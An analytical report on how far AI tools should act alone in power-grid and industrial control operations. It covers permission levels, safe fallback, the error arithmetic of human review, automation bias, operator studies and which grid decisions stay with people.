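Companies that supply industrial control systems have proposed a "bright line" beyond which generative AI may not act alone. Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, did the research behind the proposal with support from an ISA working group. Participants came from suppliers including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The ISA published the result in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, which states that it is not an official ISA position.

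| How critical the controlled system is | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as high-impact systems under NERC's CIP standards | Guides the operator, who makes the decision | May act in place of the operator |
| Medium, such as medium-impact CIP systems | Suggests specific actions; the operator chooses | May act by itself |
| Lowest, such as low-impact CIP systems | May take limited actions by itself | May act fully by itself |

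The briefing calls the person who makes the decision a "command broker". It draws the bright line between the highest and medium levels, but its criteria for generative AI require a command broker at both, so in practice generative AI could act alone only on the least critical systems.

The argument for treating the two kinds of AI differently is based on determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it and expect the same behaviour later. They can't expect that consistency from most generative AI.

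This is a good reason to restrict generative AI, but not to trust machine learning with the most critical systems. A frozen neural network can be deterministic and still give the same wrong answer every time. Testing it on one set of inputs also doesn't show how it will respond to others. The briefing notes that machine learning can adjust itself as it is used, in which case the system in operation is no longer the one engineers tested.

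In a fictional case from the same briefing, a machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power a vehicle-charging station can safely use. An AI assistant passes the advice to an operator, who raises the station's limit. The station then overloads the line, and the area loses power. The faulty component is the kind of AI that the criteria would allow to act alone. Having a person make the decision doesn't prevent the outage, because the operator has no better information than the forecast. The briefing's solution is to add software checks against live SCADA data, which set a limit outside the model.

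CISA is more cautious. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. This advice covers both machine learning and language models, but it doesn't define how strict the limit should be or ban autonomous control altogether. Neither document is binding. CISA's approach is the better default for systems that could start a cascading failure. The ISA criteria are more useful as a minimum, since they give a clear reason to refuse any generative tool that would operate critical equipment by itself.

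### Fallback: stopping the tool safely

A utility needs to be able to stop any tool that acts on its own and return the process to conventional automation or manual control. CISA advises companies to plan for AI systems to "fail gracefully" without disrupting critical operations. It also recommends that existing safety and emergency procedures include instructions for bypassing or replacing each AI system.

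Some events should stop the tool automatically. For the voltage tool, these might be a lost data feed, a reading that doesn't match nearby sensors, or three blocked commands in an hour. Blocked commands are a useful warning that the tool is issuing unsafe commands, even though the limits are working.

Any operator on shift should also be able to stop the tool without permission from a manager or the vendor and without proving that something is wrong. The tool's owner and an engineer should agree on what happened before anyone restarts it, and the vendor should not be able to restart it remotely. The stop control should block commands where they enter the control network, so that it works even if the model or its cloud service doesn't respond.

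The safe state depends on the process, and switching everything off is often the wrong choice. The voltage tool can return its capacitor banks to the fixed settings of their local controllers. For the vehicle-charging tool, the safe state is a low fixed charging limit, stored in the chargers themselves, which operators can raise gradually. Suppose a line rated at 10 MW is carrying 9 MW one evening because the tool is holding charging 2 MW below what drivers want. If the tool stops and every charger returns to full power, the load jumps to 11 MW.

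Stopping can also leave a job half done. If an AI agent is stopped after three of five switching steps, the network may be in a condition nobody planned. The operator needs a record of the steps already taken and a procedure for finishing or reversing them. The order of shutdown can also matter. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?*, an industry article, describes offshore oil and gas sites where staff must shut down pumps, compressors and other machinery in a precise sequence and can lose as much as a week of production through one misstep.

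A utility can also become too dependent on a tool to turn it off. If AI handles work that would need five people and only two are on shift, turning it off during a storm could be more dangerous than leaving it on. The utility should never give a tool more work than the fallback can take over, and should run regular drills with the tool off.

### A worked permission table

The table below applies these tests to eight actions, assuming that each tool has passed its architecture review and staged testing. The numbers are illustrative, and the levels refer to the ten-level scale. A utility might lower some levels during storms, when conditions differ most from the test data.

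| Action | Main consideration | What the AI may do | Enforced limit and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send tomorrow's demand forecast to the scheduling program | Too few power plants may be ready, but staff have hours to correct it | Act, then inform staff (level 7) | A person reviews any forecast that differs by more than 5% from the conventional one, which is the fallback |
| Open a work order to inspect a pole that looks cracked | A false alarm wastes a visit | Act, then inform staff (level 7) | At most 20 orders a day; routine inspections continue |
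| Switch a capacitor bank on a local line | An error affects a small area, and staff can reverse it quickly | Act, then inform the operator (level 7) | Voltage and switching limits; local controllers return to fixed settings |
| Reroute power after a fault on a local line | The plan could put voltage on a line where a crew is working | Act only after approval (level 5) | Crew interlock and physics check; operators switch manually |
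| Disconnect a transmission line for planned work | An error could start a cascading failure, and there is ample time for review | Recommend only (level 4) | No access to SCADA; an operator runs the N-1 check and sends the command |
| Change the pressure setting at a gas regulator station | Excess pressure could cause explosions in many buildings | Recommend only (level 4) | The controller sends the command; independent equipment prevents excess pressure |
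| Disconnect a household for an unpaid bill | Losing power can endanger health, and staff may not notice a mistake | Recommend only (level 4) | No access to the meter's remote switch; an employee checks the account and decides |
| Isolate an office laptop that may contain malware | An attack can spread in minutes, and staff can easily reconnect the laptop | Act, then inform a security analyst (level 7) | At most five laptops an hour and no OT devices; analysts take over beyond that |

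## When human approval catches errors and when it does not

For the riskier actions in the permission table, the main safeguard is a person who approves the AI's proposal or carries it out. The safety this person adds depends on how often they catch the AI's mistakes and how often they reject correct advice.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an AI tool drafts switching plans and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong plans and corrects them. The reviewer also overturns a share *f* of the correct plans and puts a wrong one in their place. The final error rate is

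*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part counts the errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts the errors the reviewer adds. If *e* is 2%, *c* is 60% and *f* is 1%, the result is 0.8% + 0.98% = 1.78%, which is hardly better than the 2% error rate without review. In 10,000 plans, the reviewer would fix 120 errors and introduce 98.

The same reviewer can help with one tool and do harm with another:

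| AI error rate | Error rate after review | Effect of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | Halves the errors |
| 2% | 1.78% | Removes about one error in nine |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | More than doubles the errors |

This reviewer improves the results only when the AI's error rate is above about 1.6%. If the vendor lowers the error rate below that, the reviewer makes the results worse.

However, a total counts a deadly error the same as a nuisance. Approving a bad plan might put voltage on a line where someone is working, while rejecting a good one might only delay the job. The utility can limit the harm from wrong rejections by having the reviewer send a rejected plan to a second engineer instead of rewriting it on the spot. Most of the 98 added errors then become delays, and only 80 of the original 200 bad plans go ahead, which makes the case for review much stronger than the 1.78% suggests.

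A utility can't look up *c* and *f* in advance. They depend on the person, the task and the design of the screen.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that result. People follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or miss problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003, after their alarms failed.

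In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that over-reliance comes from how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). An operator with six screens has good reason to look least at the one that is usually right. Reminding the operator to stay alert doesn't give them more attention to divide, so training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

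A clean way to measure automation bias is to count the cases in which a person was right at first and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This leaves out cases in which the person would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, credits the approach to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of following wrong advice was below 10% in both groups (9.0% and 3.9%), and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A utility that guards only against operators accepting wrong advice would therefore overlook those who reject correct advice. But participants answered before they saw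 the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong, and the experiment did not test errors of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers will probably approve more wrong recommendations if they can accept with one button but must fill in a six-field form to reject.

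Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, but it doesn't eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did a task from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

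Grid operators are experts doing their own jobs, so the dramatic results from online workers probably overstate the danger. The survey suggests that those workers had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations properly. But an operator approving the thirtieth routine request of a night shift may not have much more incentive than they did.

### Losing awareness and skill

An operator has to know what is happening on the network to judge a proposal. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how automation can leave control-room staff "out of the loop": they spend long periods monitoring the system, then suddenly have to take over when it fails. An operator who has watched software switch lines all morning must first work out from the screens which ones are heavily loaded, which an operator switching them by hand would already know. This adds minutes to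 the "time to understand" in the time-budget test.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work that kept people in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists her paper among works showing that automation often erodes a person's ability to catch what the machine misses.

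Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but there is little evidence on skill loss among grid operators, and none of the operator studies described below ran long enough to measure it. It is clearer that lost knowledge would take a long time to replace. According to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), an operator can need months of training to learn a different system.

CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, warns in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* that reducing human oversight can also diminish people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. An operator might remember how to open every breaker without knowing why the software has arranged the grid as it has. CIGRÉ bases the warning on concerns about over-reliance in financial markets. Its survey of 109 participants from 26 countries,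 including 58 system operators, covered where they use AI and what hinders its use, so it doesn't show whether this loss of understanding has begun.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

In the earlier transformer example, more than nine in ten alarms were false, and that share rises as faults become rarer. Suppose a detector examines a million readings, and one in 10,000 comes from a real fault. If the detector catches 99% of real faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings, it will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

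| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault (100 readings) | 99 | 1 |
| No fault (999,900 readings) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Better sensitivity would hardly change this, since a detector that caught every fault would find only one more. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would mean that about half the alarms were real.

An operator who dismissed every alarm from the original detector without reading it would be right 99% of the time but would miss nearly every fault. Experience with such a detector teaches operators to dismiss alarms they should read. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause disuse, in which people stop relying on a tool even when it could help them.

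The workload is a problem too. At 10,000 readings a day, the operator would get about 100 false alarms and one real one. If each takes three minutes to check, that is five hours of work. (The section on gas operations covers the alarm-management rules for gas control rooms.)

A second automatic check can remove most of the false alarms before they reach a person. If it is as accurate as the detector and its errors are independent, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain from the million readings.

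### What studies with control-room staff have found

In the most detailed trial of AI advice on the N-1 rule, PNNL researchers tested ACAT, an early-stage tool that uses a neural network to recommend ways to prevent overloads and voltage problems after the loss of a line or transformer. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes seven scenarios on a standard 118-bus test grid in PNNL's simulated control room. The participant solved each scenario with and without the tool, on different days.

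There was only one participant. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities.

He was slower with the tool in four scenarios and faster in three. In five of the seven, he trusted the tool less than the written procedures, giving it average trust ratings of 1.73 to 2.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. One reason was that ACAT identified locations by bus number, while operators know substations by name. Another was that it recommended disconnecting customers too often, and he solved every scenario without disconnecting any. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out his own solution, and he avoided using it in many scenarios.

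Ignoring the tool was sometimes a mistake. In one scenario with a failed transformer, he took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without it, but his solution with ACAT disturbed the grid less. The researchers' penalty score for his actions was 182 with the tool and 369 without it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since he had already seen the scenario. When he ran it again without the tool, the score was 285. In a different scenario, he tested a solution that cleared every violation but then left out a step on the main console, confident that he didn't need it, and some violations remained.

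The pilot had only one participant, so it proves very little about operators in general. Nobody can separate the effect of the tool from his habits, his memory of the scenarios or his growing familiarity with the grid. The differences in completion time were not statistically significant. The trial was useful for finding design faults, such as the bus numbers, which a developer could fix before testing the tool with more people.

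A later PNNL paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), reports more favourable figures. It found that a person with an AI recommender matched or beat the person alone in 57% of scenarios, scored by a penalty for the size of their adjustments. The person with the recommender beat the recommender alone in 83%. These percentages fit four scenarios out of seven and five out of six, so they may come from the same small pilot and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

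A study at the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT had more participants. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators needed no help, four asked for some, and nobody failed. Three of the eight then did broader tasks and gave the tool 91.7 out of 100 for usability and a workload score of zero. Trust across all eight was moderate, at 69.2.

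These results show that operators can use GridOptions easily, but not that they can tell when it is wrong. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never gave a less than ideal solution during the test, and that a more stressful situation might produce different results.

Experiments in other industries show that good advice can help people make decisions. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI support reduced perceived workload and increased awareness of the situation in a study of 47 people in a simulated chemical plant. The paper also cites a trial with 32 graduate students, in which a support system for nuclear plant procedures reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. But none of these figures measures how often people catch bad advice, which a utility needs to know before it relies on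 approval as a safeguard.

Experts may also notice weaknesses that a model's confidence scores don't show. In PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), researchers asked experts to rate their confidence in an algorithm trained on data from the eastern US grid. On average, the experts' ratings predicted aspects of the algorithm's behaviour that its confidence scores did not. The article doesn't give the number of experts or the size of the improvement.

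### What makes approval real

A utility can take several measures to help reviewers catch more errors and avoid needless rejections. Experiments support giving reviewers independent evidence and keeping false alarms down. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the case for the other measures rests mainly on reasoning.

The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Grid operators already have a good source in the simulation tool they normally use to check their own solutions before acting. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant built around this habit. It ranks possible changes in under a second, and the operator can test each one in a power-flow simulation before choosing. Like a physics check, the simulation needs its own source of network data.

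An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute for an independent check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. It also reports that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. For a switching order, the engineer could mark which breakers to open on a blank diagram before seeing the AI's draft. This takes longer, so a utility might reserve it for work where a mistake could kill someone.

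The time available for review should affect how well human approval catches errors, though researchers disagree about how much. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators think aloud as they worked. As an event gets closer, forecasts become more certain but time pressure rises. An operator could examine several plans closely during quiet hours the day before, then confirm one when the forecast is firmer, which leaves a much smaller decision for the busy period.

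Reviewers also need a manageable number of requests. Research on disuse supports keeping false alarms down, but it doesn't provide a safe number of approvals per hour. A utility can find its own limit by watching whether reviews get shorter as the queue grows. Requests beyond that limit should wait or go to another person.

Operators need the authority to refuse without penalty. An operator who had disconnected 1,500 MW in Ohio in 2003 would have had to defend a local power cut without being able to prove that it had prevented a far larger blackout. Utilities can state in a written rule that "not convinced" is a sufficient reason to reject a proposal, and managers can leave rejections out of performance reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but this is only indirect evidence for such a rule.

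The most direct way to measure *c* is for the utility to plant wrong proposals among the real ones and record how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer approves a planted proposal, a separate program must stop it from reaching equipment. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, because a missing grounding step is harder to spot than a substation in the wrong city. Small tests give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%.

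The European research project AI4REALNET has developed test protocols that could include this kind of trial. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic. The protocols cover operators' trust and workload, and the project also simulates attacks and failures.

Override rates take less work to collect but are easier to misread. In the 2% example, the reviewer would overturn about 218 of every 10,000 proposals, and 98 of those decisions would be mistakes. An override rate that looks healthy can therefore include many wrong rejections. A rate near zero is more informative. If someone approves 1,000 proposals in a row when about 22 rejections would be normal, either the tool has improved or the person has stopped checking. Planted errors can show which. Other control-room records may also help. Amazu and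 colleagues ran a chemical-plant simulation with 92 participants, mostly students, and found that some behaviour recorded in ordinary system logs helped predict whether a person would respond correctly to an alarm.

Drills with the AI off keep the fallback usable and let the utility measure operators' skill. Operators might plan and carry out one timed, simulated restoration by hand each quarter. If the same crew took 25 minutes last year and takes 40 this year, the utility has found a loss of skill before an emergency exposed it. The case for drills follows from Bainbridge's argument, but the grid studies here did not test how often operators need them.

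New users also need practice with the AI turned on. The participant in PNNL's pilot said he hadn't seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* recommends introducing such tools in increments so that operators can learn and build trust. The first weeks of use should include some of the tool's known failures so that operators also learn when not to trust it.

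### When approval only moves the blame

Weak review can be worse than none. Suppose an operator has 30 seconds to approve a switching plan, sees only the AI's own summary and has 20 more requests waiting. If the plan injures someone, the log will show that the operator approved it. The managers who bought the tool and set the pace of work can point to that log, leaving the operator with the blame for an error that almost nobody in that position would have caught. Those managers may also have skipped an interlock or a physics check because they believed that a person was checking every plan.

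NERC blamed organisations as well as individuals for the 2003 blackout, but a company running its own inquiry might blame only the person who approved the action.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a useful test of who can fairly be held responsible: the system's behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. An operator with 30 seconds to decide and no independent evidence does not meet this test, though the manager who set the time limit may well do so.

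This is a strong objection to approval as many companies might practise it, but it doesn't justify removing the person from decisions where there is time for a proper check. The tool's named owner should be accountable for the conditions of review. The log should record what the operator could see, how long they had and how many other requests were waiting, so that an inquiry can examine these conditions as well as the decision.

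The results of planted-error tests should also affect the permission table. If reviewers catch only one planted error in five, the utility shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard, even though the tool is formally at level 5. It should either fix the review or set the tool's limits as if no one were checking. If the tool's plans could put voltage on a line where a crew is working, the utility would have to withdraw the tool until the review works.

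## Electric grid operations: which decisions stay with people

Operators in an electric control room make many kinds of decisions, and no single limit on AI suits all of them. An AI forecast can go straight to the scheduling software if staff have hours to correct it. An AI-drafted switching order needs much stricter limits, because one wrong step can kill a worker.

### The operator's legal position

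NERC certifies the people who run North America's high-voltage grid in real time, and companies must fill these jobs with certificate holders. Each company must also list the real-time tasks that could affect reliability and train its staff to perform them, as Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) explain in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a PNNL report.

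NERC's TOP-001 standard also places a duty to act on the company. Under Alberta's version, AESO's *TOP 001 AB 6*, which takes effect on January 1, 2028, a company that operates transmission equipment "must act to maintain the reliability" of its area, either directly or by instructing others. Under NERC's version, companies that receive such an instruction must follow it unless they physically can't or doing so would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC also requires an assessment of the grid, including the effects of possible failures, at least every 30 minutes.

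These rules allow AI to advise operators, but operators must still meet their duties when the tool fails. If they complete an assessment at 2:00 and an AI tool fails at 2:10, they have 20 minutes to complete the next one without it. Operators should therefore always have another way to make the assessment.

Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) describes it as an open question whether regulators would impose the same penalties for a violation caused by AI as for one caused by a human decision, so a utility can't count on leniency.

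NERC published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. In March 2026, Texas RE (2026), which oversees NERC's standards in Texas, held a talk on AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks. NERC has also joined PJM, Southern Company and more than 20 other organisations in an initiative by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative will produce a framework of autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use, along with an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework could give utilities a common basis for permission tables like the one above, but it would not have the force of a NERC standard.

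### Nine processes and who decides now

Practice varies between companies, but the usual division of work is as follows.

| Process | What AI can supply | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and renewable forecasting | Expected demand, wind and solar output, and battery charge | Software produces the forecast; staff adjust it and set reserves |
| Alarm sorting | Groups of related alarms and a likely cause | The operator |
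| Contingency analysis | Faster screening of possible failures | Conventional software calculates the effects; the operator chooses a response |
| Switching orders | A draft, or a check of someone else's draft | Qualified staff write and check the order; the operator directs it |
| Generator and battery dispatch | Forecasts and warnings of bad data | Market software sets output levels; operators can override them |
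| Voltage control | Recommended equipment settings | Local controllers act on small equipment; operators direct much of the large equipment |
| Wildfire safety shutoffs | Fire risk for each line | Senior utility managers |
| Emergency load shedding | The amount to cut and a choice of circuits | Operators order planned cuts; relays act if frequency falls too far |
| Restoration | Repair priorities and estimated times | Operators, after crews confirm that a line is safe |

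### Demand and renewable forecasting

ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the software produces forecasts for the next two hours, day and week, and updates them every hour. It averages the results of seven models and uses an additional neural network in some extreme weather.

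A wrong forecast can leave too few power plants ready. Suppose operators expect batteries to supply 1,000 MW for two hours, but the batteries hold only 1,000 MWh. They will run out after one hour, and a gas plant that needs three hours to start can't replace them in time.

Averaging forecasts can also hide disagreement among the models. If six models predict 3,000 MWh and the seventh predicts 900, the average is a reassuring 2,700. The seventh model may be wrong, or it may be the only one that has detected an unusual pattern. The forecast can go to the scheduling program automatically, but a person should review it when the models disagree widely. Staff should also set reserves based on the size of past forecast errors, especially in bad weather.

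PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, found that models also need continuing attention. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pandemic reduced weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, a change that can cause model drift. PJM also tested a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. It performed exceptionally well on some connections, but PJM abandoned it because volunteers had built it and no dedicated staff could maintain it. Even a tool that only forecasts therefore needs a named owner.

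### Alarm sorting

During a major disturbance, one broken line can set off hundreds of alarms. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, estimate that transmission operators in Texas could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day in an emergency like the 2021 freeze, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. That is more than one alarm per second, so nobody could read them all.

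AI could group the alarms that follow from one fault and suggest its location. Choi and colleagues, who work mainly at the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), claim that generative AI can do this faster and more accurately than operators, but they propose the idea without giving test results. The software could mistakenly include alarms from an unrelated second fault in the same group. The operator would then send a crew to one fault without knowing about the other.

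The AI may change the order and grouping of alarms but must never delete one. The most serious alarms, such as overloads on major lines, should reach the screen by a route separate from the sorting software. Operators also need a regular test signal that shows this software is still working. FirstEnergy's operators had no such signal for their alarm system in 2003.

In another PJM trial, software detected changes in electricity use as a storm crossed the region. Staff could see the disruption but learned nothing about how to respond, so PJM ended the project. A utility should decide how operators will respond to each type of AI alarm before adding it to their screens.

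### Contingency analysis

Contingency analysis starts from the state estimator's picture of the grid. According to Choi and colleagues, transmission control rooms typically run the estimator within 60 seconds, and it solves about 99.9% of cases without AI.

The case for AI is stronger in the studies that follow. ERCOT limits the scope of some real-time optimisation studies because they need so much computing, and it suggests that machine learning could allow a wider range. An AI tool could screen thousands of combinations of failures and pass the worst to the conventional software.

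But if the tool wrongly rates a dangerous failure as harmless, operators may leave a line too heavily loaded. So the conventional software should still test every failure on the required list, and the AI should only add extra cases. If the AI misses one, operators are then no worse off than they would be without it.

Choi and colleagues also propose using generative AI for state estimation. They would hide some measurements and train the model to fill them in, much as a language model learns to predict missing words. This could help on local networks, where sensors are few. But such a model can produce a plausible answer even when its inputs make no sense. With the same inputs, a conventional estimator may fail to find a solution, which warns operators that something is wrong. Operators should therefore see which values the AI has filled in, and the AI's estimate should not replace the conventional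 one on the transmission grid.

### Switching orders

When a crew needs to work on a line, its safety depends on a sequence of checks by several people. In a typical procedure:

1. A qualified person writes the switching order and a second person checks it.
2. The operator gives each instruction to a field worker, who repeats it back, carries it out and confirms the result.
3. Workers lock or tag the open switches so that nobody closes them.
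4. The crew tests the line for voltage and connects it to the ground.
5. The operator gives a named crew leader clearance to begin.
6. When the work ends, the crew leader confirms that everyone is clear and the grounding equipment is off. Only then does the operator restore power.

An AI tool could make a deadly error at almost any step, such as naming the wrong one of two parallel lines or missing a second source of supply. A home generator or rooftop solar system, which the network diagram may not show, can put voltage on a line from the customer's end even when every utility switch is open.

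Bad data makes these errors more likely. Choi and colleagues give an example in which meters show 58 MW flowing through a line while the network model shows the breakers at both ends open. The meter may be wrong, or a breaker may be closed. An AI tool trained to remove such conflicts might report the breakers as open because that is the more common explanation. That guess could be reasonable for estimating power flows, but it is not evidence that the line is safe for a worker to touch.

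Four limits follow:

- The AI may draft an order or check one, but it must have no route to the switches.
- Nobody may treat an AI estimate as proof that a line is dead. Only a test at the work site can establish that.
- An AI checker may stop an order by finding a fault in it, but its approval can't replace the second person's check.
- Only the crew leader who received the clearance may give it up. Software must not close it because a work order has expired or a truck has left the site.

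Any automation that could restore power to the line, including fault-isolation software, must also be off for the duration of the work.

Within the third limit, AI can still check switching programs, which Cassiadoro and colleagues list among the best opportunities for automation in control rooms. A checker that finds one missing grounding step in 1,000 orders could save a life. False alarms waste only a few minutes each, unless there are so many that staff stop reading them.

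PJM's experience supports keeping people in charge of a related task, which is reading outage requests from other companies to determine whether new equipment is about to be energised for the first time. The manual process is slow and prone to error, so PJM tested machine learning on the text. One algorithm balanced false alarms and missed cases better than the others. But each company wrote its requests differently, and the text needed so much preparation that PJM kept relying on human judgement. A newer language model might read the requests more easily than the software PJM tested, but it would still need a test of how many energisations it missed.

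### Generator and battery dispatch

Software already chooses the output of most large generators. In Texas, a program called security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) searches for the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading a line. The calculation itself is conventional, but AI forecasts can affect its inputs.

ERCOT found that wrong input data caused most price anomalies in its real-time market. Its existing rule-based checks are slow, and some errors could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to find these errors and reports promising early results. The tool doesn't set any generator's output, so a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time.

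An AI tool that set output levels directly could do more harm. It might discharge every battery at 5 p.m. because prices were high, leaving nothing for a shortage at 8 p.m. It could also overload a line by moving many generators at once. The conventional program should therefore still make the final calculation, applying line limits and reserve requirements, and a separate check should reject AI inputs outside a plausible range. Operators should be able to switch to the last trusted forecast without stopping dispatch.

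Choi and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in which several AI agents negotiate a plan to cut demand at peak times. One agent represents the utility, one the market and one the customers, while a fourth looks for flaws and a fifth summarises the discussion. In their case study, the agents agreed on a plan that met the limit on consumption. But the fourth agent does not replace a power-flow calculation or a person who approves the rules customers have agreed to, especially if it runs on the same model as the others.

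### Voltage control

AI can switch small equipment on a local line by itself within fixed limits, as the voltage tool described earlier does. But one large reactor on the transmission grid can change the voltage across a wide area, and switching it wrongly can push generators towards disconnection.

For large equipment, AI should recommend a plan and an operator should approve it, ideally well before the voltage becomes a problem. Approval would have taken too long in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, but a conventional controller could respond faster without AI by connecting a reactor whenever the voltage passes a fixed threshold. AI could help engineers choose that threshold.

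### Wildfire safety shutoffs

In dry, windy weather, a utility may turn off a power line so that it can't start a fire. AI can combine weather forecasts, camera images and records of nearby vegetation to estimate each line's fire risk. PNNL and Amazon plan to test this use of AI.

When a utility uses AI to assess whether to cut power to prevent a fire, errors in either direction can kill people. If the AI underestimates the risk, a live wire may start a fire. If it overestimates the risk, thousands of people may lose power unnecessarily, including some who depend on medical equipment or electric water pumps. A risk score doesn't show how to weigh these harms, and the people affected can hold a manager accountable in a way they can't hold software.

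Forecasts usually show dangerous weather hours or days ahead, so a person has time to decide whether to shut off power. The AI should recommend which lines to shut off, show how uncertain the forecast is and list the critical customers on each line. A senior manager should then decide. The AI should not turn the power back on either, because the wind may have damaged the line and crews have to inspect it first. Relays can still disconnect a faulted line immediately, and utilities can make them more sensitive on dangerous days without using AI.

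### Emergency load shedding

Operators sometimes disconnect customers before any equipment has overloaded, because the next failure could start a cascade. PJM ordered the utility AEP to do this after a severe windstorm in 2022. PJM's tools suited the usual problem of one possible failure and one overloaded line. According to Walter and colleagues, operators instead faced 16 transmission outages, 10 possible failures that mattered and several limits at once.

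PJM researchers later developed a method for such cases. It first calculates how much demand to disconnect to relieve all the overloads together. Machine learning then groups local circuits into alternative sets that would achieve the reduction. The method worked in tests, but PJM staff concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would still need to verify the plan before sending it to a utility.

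This division of work is sensible because the calculation is too complicated to do by hand in an emergency, but the cheapest set of circuits to disconnect might serve a hospital or, as in Texas, a compressor that supplies gas to power plants. A separate program should exclude known critical circuits, and the operator should be able to choose between several plans. If the AI stops working, operators can return to the manual procedure, using circuit lists that staff prepared in advance.

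Automatic load shedding remains necessary when grid frequency falls too fast for anyone to respond, so engineers approve its settings beforehand.

### Restoration

After an ordinary storm, AI can rank repairs, estimate when power will return and suggest how to reroute supply. It can update the estimates by itself, even though a bad one annoys customers. A person should review the ranking for critical customers, because a bad ranking delays some repairs. Restoring power to a damaged line requires much more caution, because a crew may be working on it or a wire may be lying in the road.

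Restarting the grid after a complete blackout is harder still. Operators start a few power plants that don't need outside electricity to start, use them to start others, and reconnect customers in small blocks. If a block draws more power than expected, it can shut down the plants again. An AI tool might estimate from the previous day's data that a circuit will draw 10 MW, but after a cold night without power, every heater may switch on at once and the circuit may draw 20 MW.

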